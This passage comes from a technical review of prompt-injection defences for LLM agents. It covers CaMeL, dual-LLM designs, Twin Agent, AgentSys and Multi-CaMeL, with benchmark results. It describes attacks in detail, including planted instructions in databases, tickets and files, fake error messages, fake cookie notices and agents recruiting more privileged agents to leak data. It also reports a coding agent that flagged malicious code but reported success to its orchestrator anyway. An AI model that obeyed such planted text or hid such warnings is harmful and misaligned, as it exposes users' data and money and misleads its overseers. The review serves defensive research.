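| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and sanitizer only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolation and validator | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| Isolation and sanitizer | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| All three | 64.4% | 0.8% |

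Isolation by itself prevented 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. One reason is that an ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its context, so an injection can still take effect at each later step. Using a separate worker that ends after reading the injection removes most of those later opportunities. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for those that arrived in the second.

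These results don't show how much the declared fields contribute, because Wen and colleagues didn't test isolation with a worker that returned an ordinary summary instead of JSON. Much of the benefit might come from having another model read the text first, which in Wang's relay was very effective with some summarizers and useless with others.

Adding the validator and sanitizer to isolation raised the completion rate by eight points when there was no attack to stop, which is also odd. Chance may explain part of this. The overall score averages four groups of tasks, one of them quite small, so a few tasks can move it by several points.

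Attackers who targeted the returned fields did somewhat better. Against the full system, a handwritten attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, and one that a model refined automatically succeeded 2.1%. The refined attack reached 6.9% on the banking tasks, where a successful attack may move money. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that string fields can still carry malicious text.

The AgentSys paper reports that its design slightly improves an agent's performance, but it did so for only two of the six models tested, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. With GPT-5.1, the completion rate fell from 84.8% to 74.9%, while the attack success rate fell from 3.8% to 0.3%. Developers using strong models may therefore lose more performance and gain less protection. The design is also awkward for exploratory work, because the main agent has to decide which fields to request before it knows what the tool will return.

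### Hints of 100 characters

Some of the researchers who designed the typed handoffs later relaxed their ban on free text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted content, with a Safe Agent, which acts. Before each action, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a short hint in ordinary language.

The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it doesn't have to summarize the whole bug report. It only has to supply what the Safe Agent still needs for its next step, such as the name of a function that crashes, and often nothing is needed. The handoff can therefore be much shorter than a general summary without losing the detail that matters for that step.

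Software truncates or blocks any hint over 100 characters, but a short command can fit within that limit. The design relies on the assumption that short injections rarely work against the strongest models. It also uses a language model to detect and block suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent's prompt describes hints as untrusted background information.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Twin Agent |
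|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

The limit was 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 on the others. The researchers used 60 finance and customer management cases from DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark of tool-using tasks. Without hints, the bug-fixing agent fixed nothing. On AgentDojo, completion of the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three groups offset this loss in the average.

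Hu and colleagues also varied the limit in bug fixing, from 50 to 200 characters. As the limit rose, the agent completed more tasks and attacks succeeded more often, as the capacity argument predicts. They measured completion on only 20 bugs and repeated the attack ten times at each limit, so the results are good evidence for the direction of the trade-off but not for its exact shape. They don't establish that 100 characters is a safe length.

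The attacks in the table were not designed to defeat Twin Agent. For a harder test, the researchers optimized short malicious hints against the Safe Agent and its detector, then planted text in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them. The Explore Agent copied the hint every time. The Safe Agent never obeyed in single-step tests, but it carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%) when run on complete tasks. Single-step tests can therefore understate the risk to an agent that takes many steps.

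The detector blocked most of the attacks. It let at least one malicious hint through in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent obeyed in 11 of those, or 19%. That rate is uncomfortably high for a design that relies on strong models to resist short injections. The researchers reran the 11 cases five times each and the attack never succeeded again, which suggests that those bug reports were not unusually vulnerable. The reruns don't show that the attack had stopped working, since an attack that succeeds 4.7% of the time would fail 55 times in a row about 7% of the time. The researchers also chose not to use a more resource-intensive attack that adapts over several turns, which might have done better.

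Hu and colleagues describe Twin Agent as secure by design, but they also say it "provides no formal guarantees" and that stronger attacks could defeat it. The second description is more accurate, because software guarantees only the length of a hint, and everything else depends on how two models respond to the hint.

### What each design gives up

| Design | What crosses | What it guarantees | Which tasks suffer |
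|---|---|---|---|
| Typed handoffs (Jacob and colleagues) | Numbers, booleans and choices from a fixed list | No text written by the attacker reaches the privileged agent, but values may be false | Tasks that need names or explanations, such as many bug fixes |
| AgentSys (Wen and colleagues) | A JSON object that can include strings | Raw tool output stays out of the main agent's context, but strings may contain instructions | Exploratory tasks where the agent can't name the fields in advance |
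| Twin Agent (Hu and colleagues) | A free-text hint of up to 100 or 200 characters | Only the length of the hint | Few overall, though Slack tasks suffered |

Bug fixing gives the closest comparison between typed values and short text, because both teams used GPT-5.2 and reports from the same benchmark, although they selected different subsets. With typed handoffs, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, and no commands got through. Hints did not measurably reduce the number of fixes, but 4.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The hints may well be worth that risk if a programmer reviews every change before it takes effect. Errors are much less acceptable when an agent makes payments, and the information it needs, such as an amount and a choice among approved suppliers, usually fits into typed fields. Separate software should still check the amount, because the attacker may have chosen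 it.

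## What do dual-LLM designs and CaMeL guarantee for one agent?

Typed fields help when the privileged agent needs information from untrusted content to choose its next step. Many requests don't require this. An assistant can plan the steps for answering an email before any model reads it, and if it commits to that plan, an instruction in the email can't add a step. Several designs use this idea, and they differ mainly in what information they return to the privileged agent once a model starts reading the untrusted content.

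### What returns to the privileged agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The strictest design is the action selector, which turns the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the result. A customer service bot built this way can link to the customer's last order or to the password page. Text in the order can't influence the bot, but the bot also can't answer questions about the order.

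In plan-then-execute, the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls and then works through it, reading the results as it goes, so untrusted text does reach the privileged agent. Software refuses any call not on the list, so even an agent that an injection has completely taken over can use only the listed tools. Those tools may still be enough to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose list has two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

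Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model with no tools, as in the invoice example. Ordinary code can then combine the answers, or an agent with tools can do so if software has first checked that the answers can't contain instructions.

The dual-LLM design is more general, because the privileged agent can call the quarantined agent whenever a task requires it and for any kind of reading. Code-then-execute goes one step further and has the privileged agent write the whole task as a program. (The sixth design removes the user's own prompt from the context before the model writes its answer, which guards against a different attack.)

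| Design | What the privileged agent reads after planning | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing | Nothing the agent does |
| Plan-then-execute | Full tool results | The arguments of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | One checked value per document | The value for that document |
| Dual LLM with references | The names of stored results | The stored results |
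| Dual LLM with readable summaries | Whatever the quarantined agent writes | Potentially every later step |
| Code-then-execute | Nothing, unless the program fails | Values and branches in the program |

### A reference or a summary

The two dual-LLM rows show why the name alone tells a buyer very little. It leaves open what the quarantined agent hands over.

In Willison's original scheme, the privileged agent receives only a reference to the summary. A developer could change one line so that the controller returns the summary itself. The system would still have two models and the same division of tools, but the privileged agent would read text that an attacker may have influenced, so all of Wang's findings about summaries would apply. Reviewers need to check the privileged agent's complete input to tell which kind of system they have.

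FIDES, the information-flow system described earlier, falls in between because it hides tool results behind variables but plans one step at a time. When Foerster and colleagues adapted it to operate a computer, the planner couldn't react to anything on the screen because even yes-or-no results were hidden. They let the planner read those results and capped function calls at 70 per task. An attacker who controls those results can influence what the planner writes next, but only through a short series of yes-or-no choices.

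Opaque references limit what an agent can check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a database agent that never reads its query results can't judge whether they answer the user's question. A reference also doesn't remove malicious instructions from the text it stands for. Suppose the quarantined agent drafts a reply using the user's recent emails. Planted text in those emails could make it hide private information in the draft, which the privileged agent would then send without reading.

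### How CaMeL carries out a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a code-then-execute system built to fix a flaw in the dual-LLM design. Willison (2025) explains the flaw using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged agent never reads the notes, but planted text in them can make the quarantined agent return an attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

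CaMeL keeps track of where each value came from and checks this before each tool call. Suppose the user in the supplier example asks the assistant to confirm the new delivery date, using the contact address in the supplier's latest email. A plan in the style of Willison's example would look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the contact address in [email]",
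    output_schema=EmailStr
)
day = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the proposed delivery date in [email]",
    output_schema=Date
)
send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="Delivery date",
    body="We can accept delivery on [day]."
)
```

The privileged agent writes this program from the user's request and a description of the tools, before anything has opened the email. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. The interpreter is ordinary software that accepts a restricted version of Python. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record the source of the data and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

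Next, the quarantined agent reads the email and fills in the address and the date. The schemas ensure that the address looks like an email address and the date looks like a date. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the email because it computed them from the email.

Before it runs the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email. A policy is a short function that checks the tags on a tool's arguments and determines whether the call is allowed. Here it might require a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved the address, the message goes out. Otherwise the assistant asks the user for approval.

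The planted request to forward last month's invoices has no effect, because no line of the program opens an invoice. The policy blocks a false address at the final line, but a false date gets through because this policy checks only the recipient.

The privileged agent can be less isolated than this example suggests. If the program crashes, CaMeL has the privileged agent repair it, and the error message can depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that each new attempt starts without tags and that nothing formally guarantees the censoring is sufficient. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string made the result count as trusted, so the message body above would presumably lose the tag that came with the date. Developers can fix mistakes like this one, but CaMeL has no proof that rules out others.

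### What happened on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and then on. They planned to run each combination of 16 user tasks and nine injections three times, but some runs didn't finish.

| Policies | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 67% | 71% |
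| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 71% | 72% |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 38% | 30% |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 38% | 42% |

Separating the planner from the content was enough to stop more than 99% of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. If the user wants a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no line that sends money, so an injected instruction to send money can't be carried out.

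The policies stopped the remaining five attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. AgentDojo probably makes this trade-off look worse than it is, because most of its injections are instructions to do something, and planning in advance is already very good at stopping those. The policies are meant to stop false values inside a legitimate plan, and an attacker who knew that CaMeL was in use would concentrate on those.

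Other reruns also found that CaMeL had strong security but completed few tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system and found that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

A low success rate for attacks can mean that the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL resisted the injection but failed the user's task. In 4,706 (84%), the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message, often just the text it had retrieved. An agent that stops that early will rarely do what an attacker wants, whatever its defences. These runs used CaMeL as released, with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so better prompting might help a lot. Garby and colleagues' runs without policies are stronger evidence that the design works, because the agent resisted nearly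 every attack while completing over 70% of its tasks.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy for models to resist. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected original attacks worked on a recent model, even without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 2.5% against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks and PromptArmor 90%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The much larger difference in completed tasks is unlikely to be.

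PromptArmor looks like the better choice on those figures, but the case for CaMeL rests on attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the filters they tested by revising their attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against this kind of attack. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success against one detector rose from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection doesn't help much against CaMeL because its policies depend on where a value came from, not on how the text is written.

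### A false value in a valid plan

Data-flow attacks still work on any value that no policy covers, such as the delivery date in the plan above. A developer could write a stricter policy that blocks sending any text influenced by an email, but then the assistant couldn't quote an email in its reply. Roughly the same problem occurred in the banking tests, where some tasks ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The account number comes from an untrusted file, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or forged, as Fei and colleagues' gate did with the landlord's notice.

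TypeGuard, a system that Garby and colleagues cite, shows a similar loss. It enforces rules like CaMeL's through a programming language's type checker. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, turning on the rules cut its completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. According to TypeGuard's designers, many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. If so, a better planner won't recover those tasks, and the user will have to approve the blocked actions individually.

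Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. One was a payment that followed instructions in a file, a case CaMeL's designers consider outside its threat model. The other was hardly an attack, because the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, as it might for any user, and AgentDojo's scoring software found the attacker's text in the answer.

### Steering the plan from inside

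CaMeL also permits branch steering, where an attacker influences which branch of the plan runs, and how much that matters depends on the plan. An attacker who can only choose between "confirm the date" and "ask for clarification" gains almost nothing.

In two of the five successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' reruns, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that went through the instructions and had a branch for each available tool. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could use all of those tools. The plan had control-flow integrity in the formal sense, because the planner had written every branch from trusted input, but it permitted nearly everything.

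The planner had little choice, because the user's request left the actions to the file. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open:

- A request to change the user's address to one given in the message specifies everything.
- A request to pay the bill in a certain file names the action but takes the amount and the recipient from the file.
- A request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address leaves even the choice of action to the page.

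Standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request. Injections are hard to filter out when the action is left open because they can look like another item on the list.

CaMeL handles the first kind well. How well it handles the second depends on its policies, as with the bill. For the third, Foerster and colleagues describe a basic limit of the approach. The planner can't know which steps to write without reading the content, and reading the content would end the isolation. The assistant can show the list to the user and ask which items to carry out. That is safe if the user reads carefully, but it leaves the user with much of the work they wanted to delegate. The FIDES figures for AgentDojo showed that such requests aren't rare.

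### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's data-flow guarantees depend on someone having written suitable policies. Willison quotes its designers as saying they have not solved prompt injection, partly because users have to specify and maintain these policies. He adds that he has trouble thinking through such rules even after two decades in application security.

Foerster and colleagues note that there is no automatic method for deriving the policies, and that people differ in what they are willing to share. A model could write the policies, but the system's security would then depend on a model's judgment again. If the model wrote them in advance, using only trusted information, an attacker could at least not influence it.

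Asking the user whenever a policy gives no clear answer works only if the requests are rare enough that people keep reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest sorting tools by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own folders might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need the full policy and more than one form of approval. This seems sensible because it would reserve interruptions for the actions that matter. But they report no results for an agent that works this way, and someone would still have to write a rule for each tool, which they expect to become unmanageable in companies with hundreds of tools.

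All of these guarantees concern a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that they can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another.

### CaMeL with a mouse and keyboard

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs using screenshots, clicks and typing. They seem a poor match for CaMeL because they normally choose each action from a new screenshot. CaMeL's planner has no access to the screen, so it can't check whether the browser is open, for example.

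Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program that covers the likely possibilities in advance. In each part of the program, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second call checks the description against something the planner expected, such as an open login page. The answer selects a branch that the planner has already written, and the program clicks only after that.

These programs are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Of 60 tasks that an undefended agent had already solved, a version without the routine solved 11 within three attempts, and the full version solved 35.

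Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both results are weaker than they sound, because the protected agent got several attempts at each task and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked.

| Agent | Tasks | Solved by the undefended agent in one attempt | Solved with CaMeL in one attempt | Solved with CaMeL in several attempts |
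|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved undefended | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 that software could score | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |

With one attempt each, the small model's improvement becomes a loss of 15%, and Claude keeps 28% of its successes instead of 57%. The comparison for Claude is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because the undefended agent had already solved all 109 tasks once and might not solve them all again. Still, several attempts are of limited use outside a benchmark, because someone has to recognize which attempt worked, and an agent can't send an email five times to see which version was right.

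Better planners should narrow the gap. On a set of 17 tasks with five attempts each, GPT-5's plans solved 12 tasks and the weakest planners' plans solved 4, while changing the model that read the screen made little difference. All of these planners are now well behind the best available, so the gap may now be considerably smaller. The design used only 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

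### The attacks that remained

Branch steering is a bigger problem on a screen than in a banking program. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and whether it accepts cookies or buys a car depends on what is at that spot. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested two checks instead of policies. The first compared the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page. The second did the same and also asked an independent model whether the answer matched the screenshot.

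The first attack put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks nearly always include a step that finds the cookie notice and clicks it, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's request. The vision model found the fake notice, the program clicked it, and the agent landed on the attacker's page. The first check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used a simple advertisement, and the combined checks flagged 5 of 10 that used a more flexible format. Over five attempts, the first check raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the combined checks on 3. These are poor results for a defence aimed at one specific trick.

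The second attack altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model chose the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason. The attack got past both checks. The researchers computed the pixel changes for one link on one page, using the internals of a small open model. The result shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a commercial agent.

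Control-flow integrity still limits what such attacks achieve. An ordinary agent can read and obey new instructions on a malicious page, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads the page. Foerster and colleagues rank an attacker's goals by what each would require. Sending the agent to another site or making its task fail requires only one false answer from the vision model. Stealing money requires that the user has already asked for a transfer, that the agent is logged in to the bank at that moment, and that the model gives at least two false answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient field and one about the confirmation button. The attacker can't add an action that the plan doesn't contain, however convincing the forged screen is.

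## Do the guarantees hold when agents call other agents?

CaMeL protects an agent by letting its planner, the privileged model that writes the program, read only the user's request. But when one agent calls another, the second agent's "user" is the first agent, whose request may contain text from a web page or a database. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found in tests that a group of CaMeL agents doesn't keep the protection that each agent has alone.

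The agents in the study form a tree. The user talks to an orchestrator at the top, which calls specialized agents much as it would call any other tool. Each agent treats the agent that called it as its user.

### A summary that became an instruction

The test system had three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both the planner and the quarantined model. The orchestrator could call a database agent, which queried a table of job applicants, and a notification agent, which sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

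In simplified form, the orchestrator's program was:

```
info = database_agent("Retrieve the applicant information.")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize: [info]")
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: [summary]")
```

The researchers compared each agent's plan with and without the planted instruction.

| Agent | What its planner read | Plan without the injection | Plan with the injection |
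|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | Get the data, summarize it, call the notification agent | Unchanged |
| Database agent | A request the orchestrator wrote in advance | Run one query | Unchanged |
| Notification agent | A request with the summary inserted | Send one Slack message | Send the Slack message, then email the data to the attacker |

The database agent kept the query result in a variable that its planner never saw, and the orchestrator did the same with the database agent's reply. The last line of the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as its user's instruction and added an email to its plan.

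No agent broke its own rules. The notification agent followed a plan based on its user's message, which is all that control-flow integrity requires of a single agent. But across the whole system, an outsider's text had added a tool call, even though a quarantined model had summarized the text first. This is boundary laundering. The paper gives no success rate for this attack, so the example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

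The agents ran without security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues reasoned that if control-flow integrity fails, CaMeL's full guarantee fails too, and that any particular set of policies would have been arbitrary. A policy requiring a trusted recipient on the email tool would presumably have let the email through, because the notification agent's planner wrote the attacker's address into its own program, and CaMeL normally treats values that the planner writes as trusted. A policy on the orchestrator's call to the notification agent could have stopped the attack earlier, because the orchestrator's interpreter still recorded that the summary came from the database.

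### Why the failure is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if at least one tool in it returns untrusted data. This holds even if every agent in the tree has control-flow integrity individually.

The proof relies on an "expressivity assumption", which has two parts. First, for any tool an agent has, some request must make the agent call that tool and return the result. Second, for any two tools, some request must make the agent call one and then call the other with an argument that depends on the first result. The two tools can be the same, and calling another agent counts as using a tool. Most useful assistants meet this assumption, since a user may well ask one to read a page and send someone a summary.

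Since the system has at least two agents, the agent with the untrusted tool must have another agent above or below it.

- **If there is an agent below it,** some request makes the agent read the untrusted content and put it into an instruction for the lower agent. The lower agent's plan then depends on the attacker's text.
- **If there is an agent above it,** the upper agent can ask for the untrusted content, receive it, and call the same agent again with an instruction that contains it. The agent that safely handled the text as data on the first call now reads it as a command.

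The second case is less obvious because the agent follows instructions injected into text it fetched itself, so even a system with one orchestrator and one web-reading agent can fail.

The claim is only that at least one request exposes the system to attack, not that every request does. It also requires the instruction to depend fairly richly on the untrusted content. If the orchestrator can only choose between two instructions that its planner wrote in advance, the attacker gains only branch steering, which control-flow integrity permits. A system that passes only typed values between agents, like those of Jacob and colleagues, could therefore avoid the problem.

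Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that the security of multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They considered a wider range of threats, including secret collusion between agents, and many of those threats were still hypothetical. The CaMeL example is a concrete case that requires neither collusion nor a malicious agent.

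*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and having software outside it enforce the rules. One of its principles is complete mediation, which means that software checks every request that crosses a security boundary. In the CaMeL example, software could check every tool call, but nothing checked whether the orchestrator's message was fit to be used as an instruction.

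### An attack that separate protection does stop

Protecting each agent separately can still block attacks that need to change the plan of an agent whose instructions are clean. One example comes from *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), which built a similar system without CaMeL. Its database agent could read a public table of employees and, only when the person asking had permission, a private table containing their Social Security numbers.

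An attacker without permission to see the private numbers planted an instruction in the public table. When an authorized user asked an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the numbers and returned them with an instruction to email them. The orchestrator then had the notification agent send them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the person asking was entitled to see the data.

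The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on each of five models. They used ten injections, each in two versions, only one of which relied on knowing the database's structure. The table shows the average number of user queries per successful attack, with ranges covering three database sizes.

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the database structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
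| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 success in 1,500 runs | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

Hiding the structure of the database helped somewhat, but three of the models still leaked data regularly. Naik and colleagues warn that even one success in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person has access to the private data and makes one query a day, and that every query encounters the injection. An attacker could wait longer than five days, which a real leak would probably take.

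Claude Sonnet 4's resistance didn't protect a mixed system in which it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it. Attacks succeeded about once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text Claude received showed no sign of an attack. With the roles reversed, attacks never succeeded in four of six conditions and succeeded once every 84 queries in the worst. This fits the result from Wang's relay, where the choice of model mattered most for the agent that read the untrusted document.

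Claude's zero failure rate also depended on the attacker's goal. In a version with no notification agent, the injection told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. Claude then failed about once every 78 to 500 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude's training may have taught it to treat emails to strangers as suspicious, but they didn't test this.

Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the system with CaMeL protecting each agent, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence, because an attack that works one time in six would fail five times in a row about 40% of the time. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the database agent's planner wrote its query before anything read the public table, so the planted text couldn't add a query to the private table.

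This attack failed and the one on the job applicants succeeded because the users made different requests. Answering a question about someone's department doesn't require the notification agent, so the orchestrator's plan never passes the planted text to an agent with an email tool. In the job applicants case, the user asked for a summary to be sent on Slack, which required that kind of transfer, and the summary already contained the data the attacker wanted.

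### Attacks through status reports

An orchestrator also relies on other agents to report whether a step worked. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) targeted these reports in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. The paper distinguishes data, such as file contents, from the metadata that the orchestrator uses to choose the next step, such as error messages and progress updates.

The researchers' attack put a fake error message in a file or web page. The agent that opened it reported the error, and the orchestrator tried to fix it by having another agent run the attacker's code. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking. The reporting agent acts as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. It passes on the attacker's request, which the orchestrator receives as a genuine error report from a trusted agent.

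The tests covered three popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Using a malicious web page, the attack ran the code in 45% to 64% of cases on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, although the rates for individual models imply averages of 49% to 77%. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking differs from indirect prompt injection. But the fake error is an indirect injection by Greshake and colleagues' broader definition, because it is an instruction planted in outside content. The low success rates for ordinary injections therefore show only that three older templates failed. The systems remained highly vulnerable to planted text that resembled a report they expected.

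Refusals by individual models gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing the warnings on. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code.

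The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The design weakness is more lasting. A CaMeL orchestrator couldn't add a step in response to a fake error, but ordinary orchestrators are useful partly because they respond to errors.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

The security company AppOmni found a related problem in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product whose agents handle support tickets and other company records. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November.

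Aaron Costello, then a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He planted an instruction in the description of one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent called a more powerful one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

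By default, Now Assist put agents in the same channel on one team and made each new agent discoverable by the rest of its team, which made the recruitment possible. The agents also worked with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, here the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behavior, and it later clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI", because the default settings allow it.

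AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, and its report gives no success rate. But ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic finding credible. The finding also shows that an agent that reads untrusted content and has only harmless tools can still use dangerous ones indirectly, by asking an agent that has them for help. A developer who checks only the first agent's own tools might wrongly consider it quarantined.

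AppOmni recommends putting agents on separate teams, so that a ticket reader can't reach an agent with more power than its task requires. It also recommends having a person approve sensitive actions. Separate teams are probably more dependable, because they don't rely on a busy administrator noticing that a request looks wrong.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the system that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, lets agents keep working together but changes how they communicate. Each call to another agent has one argument for instructions and another for data. The orchestrator's last step in the job applicant example would become:

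```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message, never the summary. Its program can fetch the summary when it runs and have a quarantined model process it. An instruction inside the summary may therefore reach Julie, but it can't add an email to the plan.

The orchestrator's prompt tells it to use the two arguments this way, but security doesn't depend on the model complying. The interpreter enforces two rules:

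- The message can't depend on the output of any tool. If the orchestrator tries to paste the summary into it, the interpreter rejects the call.
- Values in the data argument keep their labels when they move to another agent, so that agent's interpreter still knows where they came from and who may read them.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so every message it sends does too. The same is true of every agent below it. Replacing each call with the called agent's plan gives one large plan, and untrusted content can't add a step to it. The second rule lets policies work across the whole system. For example, a policy on the email tool could block private data even after several agents had passed it along.

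False data can still do harm, as it can with a single CaMeL agent. In one of the paper's sample runs, a user wanted to invite Dora to Slack and send her feedback on her website. The orchestrator took Dora's email address from that website, and the Slack agent invited that address. Anyone who could edit the site could have put in their own address and received the invitation. The tests used no policies, so nothing would have stopped this.

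The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a message. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as when untrusted data decides whether the program changes a variable. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. The argument for the design still holds, but the current software might accept a message it should reject.

The proof covers only trees, where each agent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. It doesn't cover agents that write to a shared memory, as in Wang's relay, or that talk to each other as equals. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest keeping instructions and data separate in every channel that can influence another agent's plan. That seems right, but it would be harder to enforce when many agents can write to the same store at any time.

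### What the tests measured

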